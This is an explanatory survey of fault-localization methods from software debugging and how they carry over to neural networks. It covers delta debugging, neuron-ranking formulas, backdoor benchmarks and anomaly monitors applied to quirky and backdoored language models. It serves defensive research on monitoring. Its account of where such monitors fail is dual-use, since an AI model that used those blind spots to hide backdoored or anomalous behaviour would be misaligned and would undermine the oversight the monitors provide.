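| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | unresolved |
| 3 | 1, 2 | unresolved |
| 4 | 3, 4 | pass |
| 5 | 5, 6 | fail |
| 6 | 5 | pass |

The first two tests separate the list from its length, so the algorithm moves on to quarters. Test 5 reproduces the crash with two variables, and test 6 shows that variable 5 isn't enough. The two tests differ only in variable 6. If the list and its length had not been linked, this would have been an ordinary binary search with three tests. In the worst case, where nearly every verdict is unresolved, n differences require n² + 3n tests, or 88 for eight differences. Zeller reports that this doesn't happen in practice.

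### From cause to failure

Zeller's main case is a short C program that crashed GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Delta debugging took 21 tests, or about two seconds, to find that the crash depended on the characters "+1.0" in the C program. Finding the difference takes far fewer tests than shrinking the whole input. Zeller (2002), in *Why does my program fail?*, reports that for a nearly identical file, isolating the decisive difference took 19 tests, while reducing the input to a minimal one that still caused the crash took 857.

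Code that handles addition is scattered throughout GCC, so knowing that "+1.0" triggers the crash isn't enough for a programmer to find what is wrong. Zeller therefore applied the algorithm to the compiler's internal state. He ran GCC on the crashing file and on a copy without "+1.0", paused both runs at the same point, and used a debugger to list every variable and data structure in memory. Partway through, the states differed in 871 places. The first test copied 436 of these differences into the passing run, and GCC stopped with an error about inconsistent data. After 44 tests only one difference was left, an extra "plus" node in the tree that GCC uses to represent the program. Shortly before the crash, the states differed in 1,224 places, and 15 tests narrowed these to a single pointer, which made part of the tree loop back on itself.

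Together, the results form a cause-effect chain. The input contained "+1.0", which produced a plus node, which led to a loop in the tree, and GCC crashed because it followed the loop forever. The programmer then has to judge where the chain goes wrong. A plus node is a reasonable result of an addition, but a tree should never contain a loop. Further searches between those two points led to seven lines of code that rewrite (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The code used the same copy of c in both places, and making a second copy fixed the bug.

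Activation patching is the counterpart of this method for neural networks. Zeller was most surprised by how often a program keeps running after its variables are overwritten. He attributes this partly to the new values coming from a real run, and partly to the unresolved verdict, which filters out the mixtures that don't work.

The method can only find things that differ between the two runs. Zeller also tried it on the sorting program that receives a length one too large. The two runs differed in 12 variables, and the algorithm correctly found that the failure occurred because one array entry was 0 instead of 7. But the length was wrong in both runs, so the search could not identify it, and the programmer still had to work out why the sort was accessing that entry. *Causal Testing* (2018) similarly objects that delta debugging can minimize an input or a set of changes but doesn't explain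 why the code is faulty. A backdoored model would present the same problem, because a flagged input and a normal one pass through identical weights. Comparing the runs could show which activations carry the trigger's effect, but not which weights store the backdoor.

### Changing the code and rerunning the tests

Mutation-based localization does alter the stored program. It makes many slightly edited versions, known as mutants, reruns the tests on each, and looks at what changes. Take the checkout program from the previous section, where line A (the discount) is wrong, lines B (the sum) and C (the express charge) are correct, and tests 5 and 6 fail. Here is what happens if we halve or double the amount in each line:

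| Line | Edit | Passing tests that now fail | Failing tests that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take off $5 | 4 | 5 |
| A | take off $20 | 4 | 6 |
| B | halve the sum | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| B | double the sum | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| C | add $7.50 | none | none |
| C | add $30 | none | none |

Each edit to line A repairs one failing test, though neither is the right fix, and no edit to the other lines repairs any. MUSE, one of two mutation-based methods in the comparison by Pearson and colleagues, relies on this pattern. Editing a correct line will mostly break passing tests, whereas editing a faulty line is likely to do less harm and may help. The other method, Metallaxis, looks for edits that affect mainly the failing tests. This helps with a weakness of ordinary spectra, which count a line as involved in a test whenever it runs. If editing the line doesn't change the test's result,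 the line probably didn't matter in that test.

Both methods depend on having suitable edits. A mutant can exactly reverse an artificial defect that swapped a plus for a minus, so results on artificial defects probably overstate how well the methods work. A missing check is harder to locate, because small changes to existing lines may not come close to adding it.

Mutation-based methods also require a lot of computation. With three edits to each of 10,000 statements and a suite of 500 tests, a full analysis would take 15 million test runs, although skipping tests that never reach the edited line would save many of them. Küçük and colleagues timed predicate switching, a related method that requires less computation. It reverses individual branch decisions during a failing run, without editing the code, to see whether the output becomes correct. It took 660 seconds on average, compared with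 56 for UniVal and 4 for Ochiai and DStar.

### What each method requires

| Method | Failing runs | Passing runs | Altering and rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical debugging | about 10 to 40 per bug | usually hundreds or thousands | no |
| Causal adjustment | several, in varied conditions | many, in varied conditions | no |
| Delta debugging | one | one, similar to the failing run | yes, the program's state |
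| Mutation-based localization | at least one | a test suite | yes, the code |

When a monitor has flagged only one run, the number of failing runs a method needs matters most. Statistical debugging would have almost no data to work with, while delta debugging could start immediately if someone supplied a similar input that the monitor doesn't flag. Altering and rerunning is also easier in a neural network than in most software, because anyone with the weights can overwrite any activation, and every activation has a counterpart in the other run. By contrast, Zeller had to match up two differently shaped data structures before he could copy anything.

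The automated test is a bigger obstacle. A script can easily detect whether GCC crashes, but a flagged input may produce output that looks normal. If the monitor's flag has to serve as the test, delta debugging will find the smallest change in the model's state that turns the flag on or off. That change would be a cause of the flag, but it might not affect what the model does.

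## What happened when fault localization was applied to neural networks?

Researchers have applied fault localization to neural networks in two ways. Some look for bad neurons in a trained network. Others look for bugs in the program that defined and trained it, such as an unsuitable loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or a learning rate that is too high. The first approach is closer to anomaly monitoring, which would also work on a finished model. The second is useful here mainly because real bugs often come with a known fix, which researchers can use to check whether a tool located the bug correctly.

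### Hit counts for neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) ranks the neurons of image classifiers with Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar. Each labelled image is a test, which fails if the network misclassifies the image. Every neuron runs on every image, so a neuron counts as hit only when its activation exceeds a preset threshold. *DeepFault* counts hits only in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output.

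Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images of the digit 3 and gets 40 of them wrong. For one neuron, the four counts might be:

| | Wrong class | Right class |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron above threshold | 36 | 48 |
| Neuron below threshold | 4 | 912 |

Tarantula gives this neuron (36/40) / (36/40 + 48/960) = 0.95, and Ochiai gives 36 / √(40 × 84) = 0.62. For DStar, Eniser and colleagues used an exponent of 3. They analysed each class separately because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons. They then took the k highest-scoring neurons, since a classification usually depends on many neurons and a single one would explain little. They broke ties by ranking the neuron closer to the output first.

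If the threshold is too low, many neurons will have a hit on nearly every image, and their counts will be uninformative. Rashedi and Schupp set the threshold to zero in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025) and found that this spread the scores reasonably well on their networks. They expect networks in which most neurons are active on most inputs to need a higher value.

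### Testing the ranking by exciting neurons

Eniser and colleagues could not check their rankings directly, because no one knew which neurons were faulty, or whether any were. Instead, they tested whether exciting the suspicious neurons would cause errors. Starting with an image that the network classified correctly, they calculated how much each suspicious neuron's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. They averaged these values over the neurons and changed the pixels accordingly, by at most 10% of the pixel range. Then they checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, distributed similarly across the layers.

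The experiments used six small networks. Three classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 95% to 97% accuracy, and each had 150 or 160 hidden neurons. The other three classified tiny colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, with 70% to 76% accuracy. The largest had 1.25 million weights. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network still classified correctly when k was 10, so lower numbers mean exciting the neurons did more damage.

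| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On MNIST, exciting the neurons chosen by any of the three formulas disturbed the network far more than exciting random neurons. On CIFAR-10, there was no statistically significant difference between DStar and random selection for any value of k. The researchers attribute this to DStar's preference for neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final decision. Ochiai also did poorly on the third CIFAR-10 network, where exciting 50 of its chosen neurons disturbed the network less than exciting 50 random ones. The loss on the altered images was 0.04 for Ochiai and 0.48 for random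 selection.

The formulas had performed almost equally well on real bugs in Java programs, but on neural networks the method worked with only some of them. Results from software are therefore a poor guide to which formula to use on a network.

### Influence is not a defect

Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons have badly trained weights, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Suppose the neuron in the example above responds to closed loops and helps the network recognize the digit 8. Most of the 40 misclassified 3s have nearly closed loops, and the network mistakes them for 8s. The neuron is active in most of these failures and in few of the successes, so it gets a high score. If we alter a normal 3 to excite the neuron, the network may well classify it as an 8. Yet the neuron is working correctly, and the defect, if there is one, may be in other neurons that should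 have responded to the gap in the loop.

The test therefore shows that the formulas can find neurons with a strong influence on a particular kind of error. This is more than a correlation, because the researchers altered the inputs and observed the result. But they changed the whole image, which affects many neurons besides the k they targeted, and they noticed that the altered images often raised the activations of the next most suspicious neurons too. They never altered a suspicious neuron to see whether the original errors went away, which Zeller requires before calling something a cause.

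Rashedi and Schupp treat DeepFault only as a way to generate adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They compare it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel in the direction that increases the network's error and doesn't identify any neurons. An updated version of DeepFault took 322 seconds to make 9,000 altered images on one network and 495 on another, while the fast gradient sign method took less than two seconds on each. Their own version, which counts hits in only one layer and processes its neurons in parallel, took about one second. On larger models, the neuron-based approach needed only a third as much memory as the fast gradient sign method. These speed and memory results are good reasons to use hit counts for making adversarial images, but they have little to do with finding a fault.

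### Pathways instead of single neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault scores each neuron separately, although an error passes through a chain of them. Their method, NP-SBFL, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find which neurons mattered for each classification. This technique passes the score of the chosen class backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. In every layer, NP-SBFL keeps the smallest group of neurons that accounts for a set fraction of the score (70% in the experiments) and calls them critical.

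NP-SBFL then counts hits as DeepFault does, scores the critical neurons, and links the top k in each layer into a suspicious pathway. To test the pathway, it alters images in stages, first to excite the suspicious neurons in the first layer, then to excite those in the second while trying to keep the first group active, and so on.

The main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula and 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. The name is misleading because the rate seems to measure how often the suspicious neurons were active in the altered images that the network misclassified, not how often the method finds a fault. DeepFault scored 100% on the third CIFAR-10 network even though that network still classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly.

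The percentage of altered images that the networks still classified correctly is more informative. Hashemifar and colleagues also tried the pathway neurons with ordinary, single-stage alteration, which helps to separate the choice of neurons from the way of exciting them. These are their results with Ochiai, with k at 10 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10:

| Network | DeepFault | Pathway neurons, one stage | Pathway neurons, in stages |
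|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 68% | 75% | 41% |
| MNIST 2 | 69% | 64% | 35% |
| MNIST 3 | 78% | 73% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 73% | 80% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 86% | 46% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 99.6% | 68% | 15% |

Replacing DeepFault's neurons with the pathway neurons lowered the average from 79% to 68%, but gave worse results on two of the six networks. Exciting the same pathway neurons in stages lowered it from 68% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from altering the images more effectively. The staged method also altered them more. On MNIST with k = 10, its total change in pixel values was more than twice DeepFault's. There is some evidence that pathways help on the second and third CIFAR-10 networks, but the experiment gives no strong reason to think that NP-SBFL is better at finding faults.

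The first column also raises a problem for DeepFault. The networks have the same architectures and accuracies as in the 2019 experiments, and DeepFault has the same settings. Using Ochiai, Eniser and colleagues reported that 13% to 23% of altered MNIST images were still classified correctly, but Hashemifar and colleagues got 68% to 78%. The original figures come from 100 images per network, and the later ones from more than 9,000. The later study has no random control, so we can't tell how much of DeepFault's advantage remained. If choosing neurons at random again left 75% to 87% of images correctly classified, the advantage would have been small.

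The two methods also differ in which neurons they select. DeepFault with Ochiai and NP-SBFL with Tarantula picked many of the same neurons in the fully connected MNIST networks, but had far fewer in common in the CIFAR-10 networks, which were convolutional (they apply small pattern detectors across the whole image). It is impossible to say which selection is better without knowing which neurons are at fault.

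### Switching neurons off

A more direct test is to intervene on the neurons. IDNN, a method from 2024, searches for the smallest set of neurons that it can freeze to make an unwanted behaviour disappear. The idea comes from failure isolation in software. In tests on five datasets, covering backdoors, unfair decisions, and unusually poor accuracy on one class, freezing a very small set of neurons was enough in each case, without retraining. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) had earlier combined a causal search for the neurons responsible for the fault with adjustment of their weights. Its method, CARE, reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to less than 1%.

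These results are better evidence than adversarial images, because changing the chosen neurons removes the unwanted behaviour. That makes those neurons a sufficient place to intervene, but the defect may be elsewhere. In the invoice example from the first section, freezing any one of the layer 3 neurons, the layer 6 head or the layer 20 block could remove the backdoor.

More recent work has moved from neurons to individual weights, where a defect is stored. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a method for networks that treat groups of people unfairly. For every weight in a layer, the method uses the gradient of the loss to calculate how responsible the weight is for misclassifications within each group. It also calculates how strongly the weight influences the final decision. Neither calculation requires a threshold for what counts as a hit.

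*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging inside a vision model to find a small set of units that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. In convolutional networks, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image a particular pattern occurs. In vision transformers, they are the vectors for 196 patches of the image at the start of the last block.

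The procedure tests a group of units by setting them to zero and running the rest of the model. It drops the group if the prediction stays the same. In an example with eight units, only units 2 and 4 are necessary for the prediction. The procedure can drop units 5 to 8 together, but has to drop units 1 and 3 individually. It stops when dropping any single remaining unit would change the prediction.

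Khadka and colleagues turned the selected units into heat maps of the image and compared them with those from seven other methods, using 2,000 photographs and eight models. DD-CAM's maps ranked first in 15 of 18 comparisons of how well the maps reflected the models' decisions, with results averaged within each of three groups of models. On 1,000 chest X-rays marked by radiologists, DD-CAM's highlighted area had an overlap score of 0.26 with the marked area, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.18 for the next best method. The search averaged 1.5 to 2 seconds per image, which is slow compared with gradient-based methods but fast enough for examining a single flagged input.

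DD-CAM explains predictions, whether or not they are right, and was not designed to find faults. Unlike Zeller's method, it has no second run to compare with, so its result includes everything needed for the prediction, normal or abnormal. To isolate what was unusual about a flagged input, one would have to replace the units with their values from a similar normal input instead of with zeros. In a transformer, the patches are places in the image, so knowing that patch 57 was necessary doesn't tell us which head or MLP block was responsible. Still, DD-CAM shows that the search algorithm works on modern vision models with about 200 interacting parts.

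### Backdoors in known neurons

Measuring the accuracy of fault localization directly requires networks whose faulty neurons are known. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 1,654 such networks across four architectures and three datasets. They chose a set of neurons in an image classifier, used one of four attacks to put a backdoor into those neurons, and recorded those neurons as the correct answer. They varied the number of neurons and how much those neurons contributed to the network's normal predictions.

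They then tried six ways of choosing suspicious neurons, four from research on backdoor defence and two from software engineering. The neurons a method picked overlapped with those that carried the backdoor by an average of 17.64%, on a weighted measure. The unweighted version divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of 100 neurons would score 17.6% if they shared 30. Removing or retraining the chosen neurons was only partly effective against the backdoors.

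This is the most relevant result for a monitor that tries to locate a backdoor, and it is discouraging. Xiao and colleagues assumed that a backdoor resides mainly in particular neurons and built theirs that way. Ordinary training on poisoned data might spread a backdoor more widely, which would make it harder to locate or leave no clear answer about where it is. But a method that misses most of the planted neurons can still find the right layer, which might be all an investigator needs.

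### Bugs in the training program

The second line of work is more practical. A developer writes a short program to build and train a network, and wants to know why the network learns badly. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) records the values passing between layers during training and checks them for warning signs, such as numerical errors, a rising loss, or weights that stop changing. When it finds one, it stops training and reports the layer and the stage of the calculation where it found the problem.

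In one DeepLocalize example, from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the developer had chosen the wrong loss function and left out two activation functions. The tool reported an error in the second layer, during the backward pass that adjusts the weights. The developer still had to trace the error to the loss function, where the backward pass starts. Of 40 real buggy programs, DeepLocalize detected bugs in 34 and localized them in 21. The best built-in check in Keras, a popular library for building networks, detected bugs in 32 and localized none.

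*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) applied mutation to the same problem. Its tool, deepmufl, makes small changes to a trained model and uses their effects to rank the model's layers. It ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of 109 bugs from Stack Overflow. Using only a selection of the mutants halved the running time and lost only four of the 53. Comparing deepmufl's success rate with the 3% of Java defects that the best spectrum-based methods ranked first would be unfair to the Java methods, because a small network has only a handful of layers while a program has thousands of lines.

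### When many changes cure the same fault

By 2024, several such tools existed, and each had performed well in its developers' own tests. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them on 22 faulty programs. Nine of the programs contained real bugs, the only ones from an earlier collection of 58 that could be reproduced reliably. The other 13 had one artificial fault each.

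For every program, the researchers compared each tool's output with the known fix. Recall is the share of the settings changed in the fix that also appeared in the tool's list, and precision is the share of the listed settings that the fix changed. If the fix changed the learning rate and the loss function, and the tool listed the learning rate and the number of training rounds, recall and precision would both be 0.5. A tool called DeepFD had the highest average recall, 0.31, and the highest average precision for any tool was 0.23.

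Those figures assume that each fault has one correct fix. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other fixes for up to 48 hours per fault. Starting with the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times, and kept the versions that performed at least as well as the one before. Any version that also matched or beat the known fix counted as an alternative.

The search found alternatives for 18 of the 22 faults, with an average of 69 per artificial fault and 28 per real one. Many had little in common with the original. For one real bug, taken from a Stack Overflow question, the known fix changed the activation functions, the loss function and the learning rate. The search found 13 other fixes that worked at least as well, and on average they differed from the known fix in nine or ten of the program's 12 settings.

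When the researchers accepted any of these fixes, DeepFD's average recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61. The recall of the other three tools rose too, though by less:

| Tool | Recall, one known fix | Recall, any equivalent fix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first column underrates the tools because it counts a tool as wrong for suggesting a change that would have worked. The second overrates them because it takes the highest recall over all the accepted fixes for each fault. With dozens of fixes to choose from, even a poor list of suggestions has a good chance of matching one.

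DeepFD covers only five types of fault, and for 12 of the 13 artificial faults, it listed three or four of the five. Nine of the 13 were of a type it covers. Random lists of the same lengths would have included the right type 5.4 times on average, while DeepFD's lists included it four times, so its recall on these faults gives no evidence that it can tell the types apart. A comparison with random lists would also show how much of the rise to 0.61 came from accepting more answers.

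DeepFD's recall may also overstate how well it locates faults, because it lists types of settings without saying which layer they belong to. Two of its correct answers concerned an activation function in a particular layer, and leaving them out lowers its recall, measured against the single known fix, from 0.31 to 0.21.

Programs have a mild form of the same problem. Pearson and colleagues had to accept several places where a programmer could add a missing check. The problem is much more serious in a neural network, because training adjusts all the layers together and a change in one part can make up for a fault in another. The location of a fault can then mean either where someone introduced it or where a change would fix it. Xiao and colleagues' labels mark the first kind of location, and the search for alternative fixes finds the second. A localization method could do well by one standard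 and badly by the other, so any score for a ranking of components is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which standard they used and how a random ranking would have scored.

### Faults in transformers

The tools in the 2024 comparison were built for neural networks in general and can't distinguish the parts of a transformer. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFault++, which can. It first detects whether a training run is faulty. It then assigns the fault to one of 12 categories of component, such as the attention mask (which controls which tokens a position can draw on) or the projections that prepare vectors for the attention heads. Finally, it classifies the cause as one of 45.

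Jahan and colleagues give an example of why measurements inside components are necessary. A function in a widely used library merged three attention projections into one for speed, but left the old ones in place. Developers who then fine-tuned the model trained the old projections, which no longer affected the output. The program ran without errors and the loss went down, but the model's behaviour didn't change. DEFault++ records how each component behaves during training, including whether updates to the projections have any effect. It then combines these measurements using a graph of how faults can spread between components.

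To train DEFault++, the researchers introduced faults into seven language models with up to 125 million parameters and collected 5,556 labelled runs. It detected faults with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.83 and 0.91 on combinations of model and task that it hadn't been trained on. The researchers also asked 21 developers to choose repairs for faulty models. The developers chose correctly 57.1% of the time without help and 83.3% with DEFault++. This is evidence that telling people where a fault is can help them, at least when they are also told its likely cause.

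DEFault++ works on training runs, whereas an anomaly monitor has to work on a single input to a trained model. DEFault++ also identifies a kind of component, not a particular head or layer. It learns from labelled examples of each kind of fault, which an anomaly monitor doesn't have.

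## How much do existing anomaly detectors say about location?

Most mechanistic anomaly detectors measure how far the model's activations lie from their usual values on the trusted set. This measurement contains some information about location, because each activation belongs to a particular layer or component. But researchers have mostly used it to decide whether an input is anomalous. There is less evidence about where the anomaly lies, and some of it is misleading.

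### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each measurement normally varies and which measurements normally rise and fall together. Suppose a monitor records one number per layer. On the trusted set, each number has an average and a standard deviation. A layer's z-score on a new input is the number of standard deviations between its value and that average. If the layers varied independently, the squared distance would be the sum of the squared z-scores:

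D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

If three layers have z-scores of 1, −2 and 4, the squared distance is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21, and the third layer contributes 16 of it. The layers can be ranked by these contributions without further calculation.

Layers don't vary independently, however, because each one works on what earlier layers added to the residual stream. The full formula corrects for this. For two layers whose z-scores have a correlation of r, it is

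D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the correction makes a big difference:

| z-scores | D² ignoring the correlation | D² with the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 3 and 0 | 9 | 47.4 |

In the first row, the two layers move together, as they normally do, so the second layer's high value adds little to the distance. In the second row, the first layer moves without the second. Trusted inputs almost never produce that combination, so the distance is five times as large, even though the second layer's value is exactly average.

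### Dividing the distance between components

We can divide the 47.4 between the two layers in several ways. One is to split the middle term of the formula equally between them. Another is to take the layers in order, measuring how unusual layer 1 is by itself and then how unusual layer 2 is given layer 1. Layer 1 is three standard deviations from its average, which contributes 9. Given that, we would expect layer 2 to be about 2.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so its value of 0 is 6.2 standard deviations too low and contributes 38.4. We can also take the layers in the opposite order, or average the results from the two orders.

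| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the middle term equally | 47.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, then layer 2 given layer 1 | 9.0 | 38.4 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 given layer 2 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 28.2 | 19.2 |

Each row adds up to the right total, but the rows differ on which layer is more suspicious. A backdoor trigger may have pushed layer 1 up, with layer 2 unchanged because it never responds to that kind of signal. Or this may be an ordinary input on which both layers should have been at 3, but the trigger suppressed layer 2. Both explanations give the same two z-scores, so we can't determine from any division of the distance whether layer 1 moved wrongly or layer 2 failed to move. The order of computation is at least a fact about the network, which is a reason to prefer the second row, but to settle the question someone would have to alter one of the layers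 and see what happens.

Splitting the middle term can also give a layer a negative share. With z-scores of 3 and 1, layer 1 gets 33.2 and layer 2 gets −8.9. It isn't obvious what a negative contribution to an anomaly would mean.

The method from the first section, which projects what each head and MLP block wrote onto the anomalous direction, has the same weakness. Suppose a block normally cancels what an earlier block writes, but writes nothing on this input. The earlier block's output differs from its average, so the projection can assign the whole anomaly to that block. Ignoring correlations avoids the ambiguity, but the simple sum then gives 3 and 3 twice the score of 3 and 0, even though the second pattern is much stranger.

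### Detecting when a model answers as Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of detectors on models trained to answer in two ways. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B so that the answer depended on a name in the prompt. The model should answer correctly when the name is "Alice-like" and follow a fixed, faulty rule when it is "Bob-like". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detectors had to treat Alice's prompts as normal and flag Bob's. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the output alone may not reveal which rule the model used.

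The first version, developed at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used only the names Alice and Bob. Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on it, but the absence of the word "Alice" could have been enough to produce that score. Johnston's team therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used 12 others from each group. The trusted questions also came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter, so that normal test inputs would differ somewhat from trusted ones.

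The detectors used two main kinds of measurement. Activation features are the values in the residual stream at each layer. Attribution features estimate, for each attention head, how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's output were replaced with its average value. (The estimates are calculated from gradients, which avoids a separate run for each head.) Attribution features look more useful for localization because each one estimates a single head's effect on the answer.

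The table gives the AUROC for both kinds, using the local outlier factor as the anomaly score. This score compares how sparse the trusted data are around a test input with how sparse they are around its nearest neighbours. The detector computes a score at each layer and then combines the scores.

| Task | Mistral, activation | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activation | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
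| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Squaring | – | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
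| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Averaged over the tasks, activation and attribution features both scored 0.85 on Mistral, but on Llama they scored 0.76 and 0.73 respectively. With the Mahalanobis distance instead, activation features averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and attribution features averaged 0.83 and 0.64. The best detector overall, which also had access to the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

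Some of the low scores may reflect problems with the tasks rather than the detectors. Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, so there was nothing to detect. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set, which made Alice's test prompts look anomalous too. But Llama did learn both behaviours on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still mostly failed. EleutherAI concluded in a second update that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods would not reliably detect, and lowered the priority of the work.

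The implication task on Mistral is the most interesting result for localization. Activation features were at chance, but attribution features scored an AUROC of 0.96, so the estimated effects of the heads carried information that was not in the activation score. The published results don't show which heads behaved unusually, because the detector combines all the heads in a layer into one score and the results are reported as AUROCs.

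### Agreement between detectors

Detectors based on activations nearly all succeed and fail in the same places. Johnston and colleagues trained a separate detector for each task and layer and compared the results. On activations, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance also had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of learned features that were active on the test input but on none of the trusted inputs. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60.

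These correlations concern how well the detectors did on each combination of task and layer. Two detectors could have a correlation of 0.97 and still disagree about individual inputs, or about which component was unusual. The correlations do suggest that a monitor can switch from raw activations to learned features, which are easier to interpret, without losing much accuracy.

Combining activation and attribution features didn't work better than activations alone, although the lower correlation of 0.60 had suggested it might. In EleutherAI's first round of tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.87 with activations alone and 0.85 with both.

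### What "best layer" meant

The detailed results list a "best layer" for every detector on every task, but this layer probably doesn't show where the anomaly is, because the same layers recur across tasks. For the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the best single layer is 25 on all nine tasks reported for Mistral and 10 on all ten for Llama. Anomalies as different as faulty addition and faulty geography are unlikely to peak in exactly the same layer.

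The appendix to EleutherAI's first update defines the best layer as the one with the highest AUROC averaged over all the datasets. The captions in the later paper describe it as the highest AUROC in any layer, but this can't be right, because on the hemisphere task with Mistral, the best layer (25) has an AUROC of 0.796, which is below the average of 0.812 over all layers. For the Llama detectors that use learned features, EleutherAI chose layer 23 from only two options, because it had those features only for layers 23 and 29. The "best layer" is therefore a good setting for a detector, but it doesn't show where a particular anomaly is.

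Plots of the activations are more informative. On the population task, Mistral's layer 1 activations formed clusters unrelated to Alice or Bob. The two groups were clearly separate by layer 16 and further apart by layer 28. On the sentiment task, the groups still overlapped at layer 16 and had separated only slightly by layer 28. Johnston and colleagues also measured the separation at each layer by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. A real monitor could not calculate the ratio, because the calculation requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. The residual stream also carries information forward, so an earlier layer may have created a wide gap seen at layer 28.

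EleutherAI also made one direct attempt to find the components that switch the model between Alice and Bob. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated how swapping the signal between two components would change the answer. On several tasks, the connection between the MLP blocks in the model's last two layers (from layer 30 to layer 31) seemed to matter a great deal. The attribution detectors could not have identified this connection because they covered only attention heads. Like the separation ratio, swapping signals this way requires known examples of the anomaly.

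### Scoring what each layer adds

A detector can avoid part of the accumulation problem by measuring what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the running total. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, introduce a monitor that does this. It processes the prompt, stops before the model writes anything, and takes the vector that each layer ℓ adds at the last position. Call this vector δ. For each of its numbers, the monitor knows the average μ and the standard deviation σ from 200 normal inputs. The layer's score is

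s = √( Σ ((δⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² )

where j runs over the numbers in the vector. This is the simple version of the Mahalanobis distance, without correlations. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per vector, far too many for 200 examples to show how they all vary together.

The second step does include correlations, but only between layers. The monitor converts each layer's score to a z-score, so that the layers are on a common scale, and combines them:

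D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) )

Here z is the list of layer z-scores, z̄ is its average on normal inputs, and P is the inverse of the layers' covariance matrix, adjusted to make the estimate more stable. If D exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the model's answer. The calculation adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

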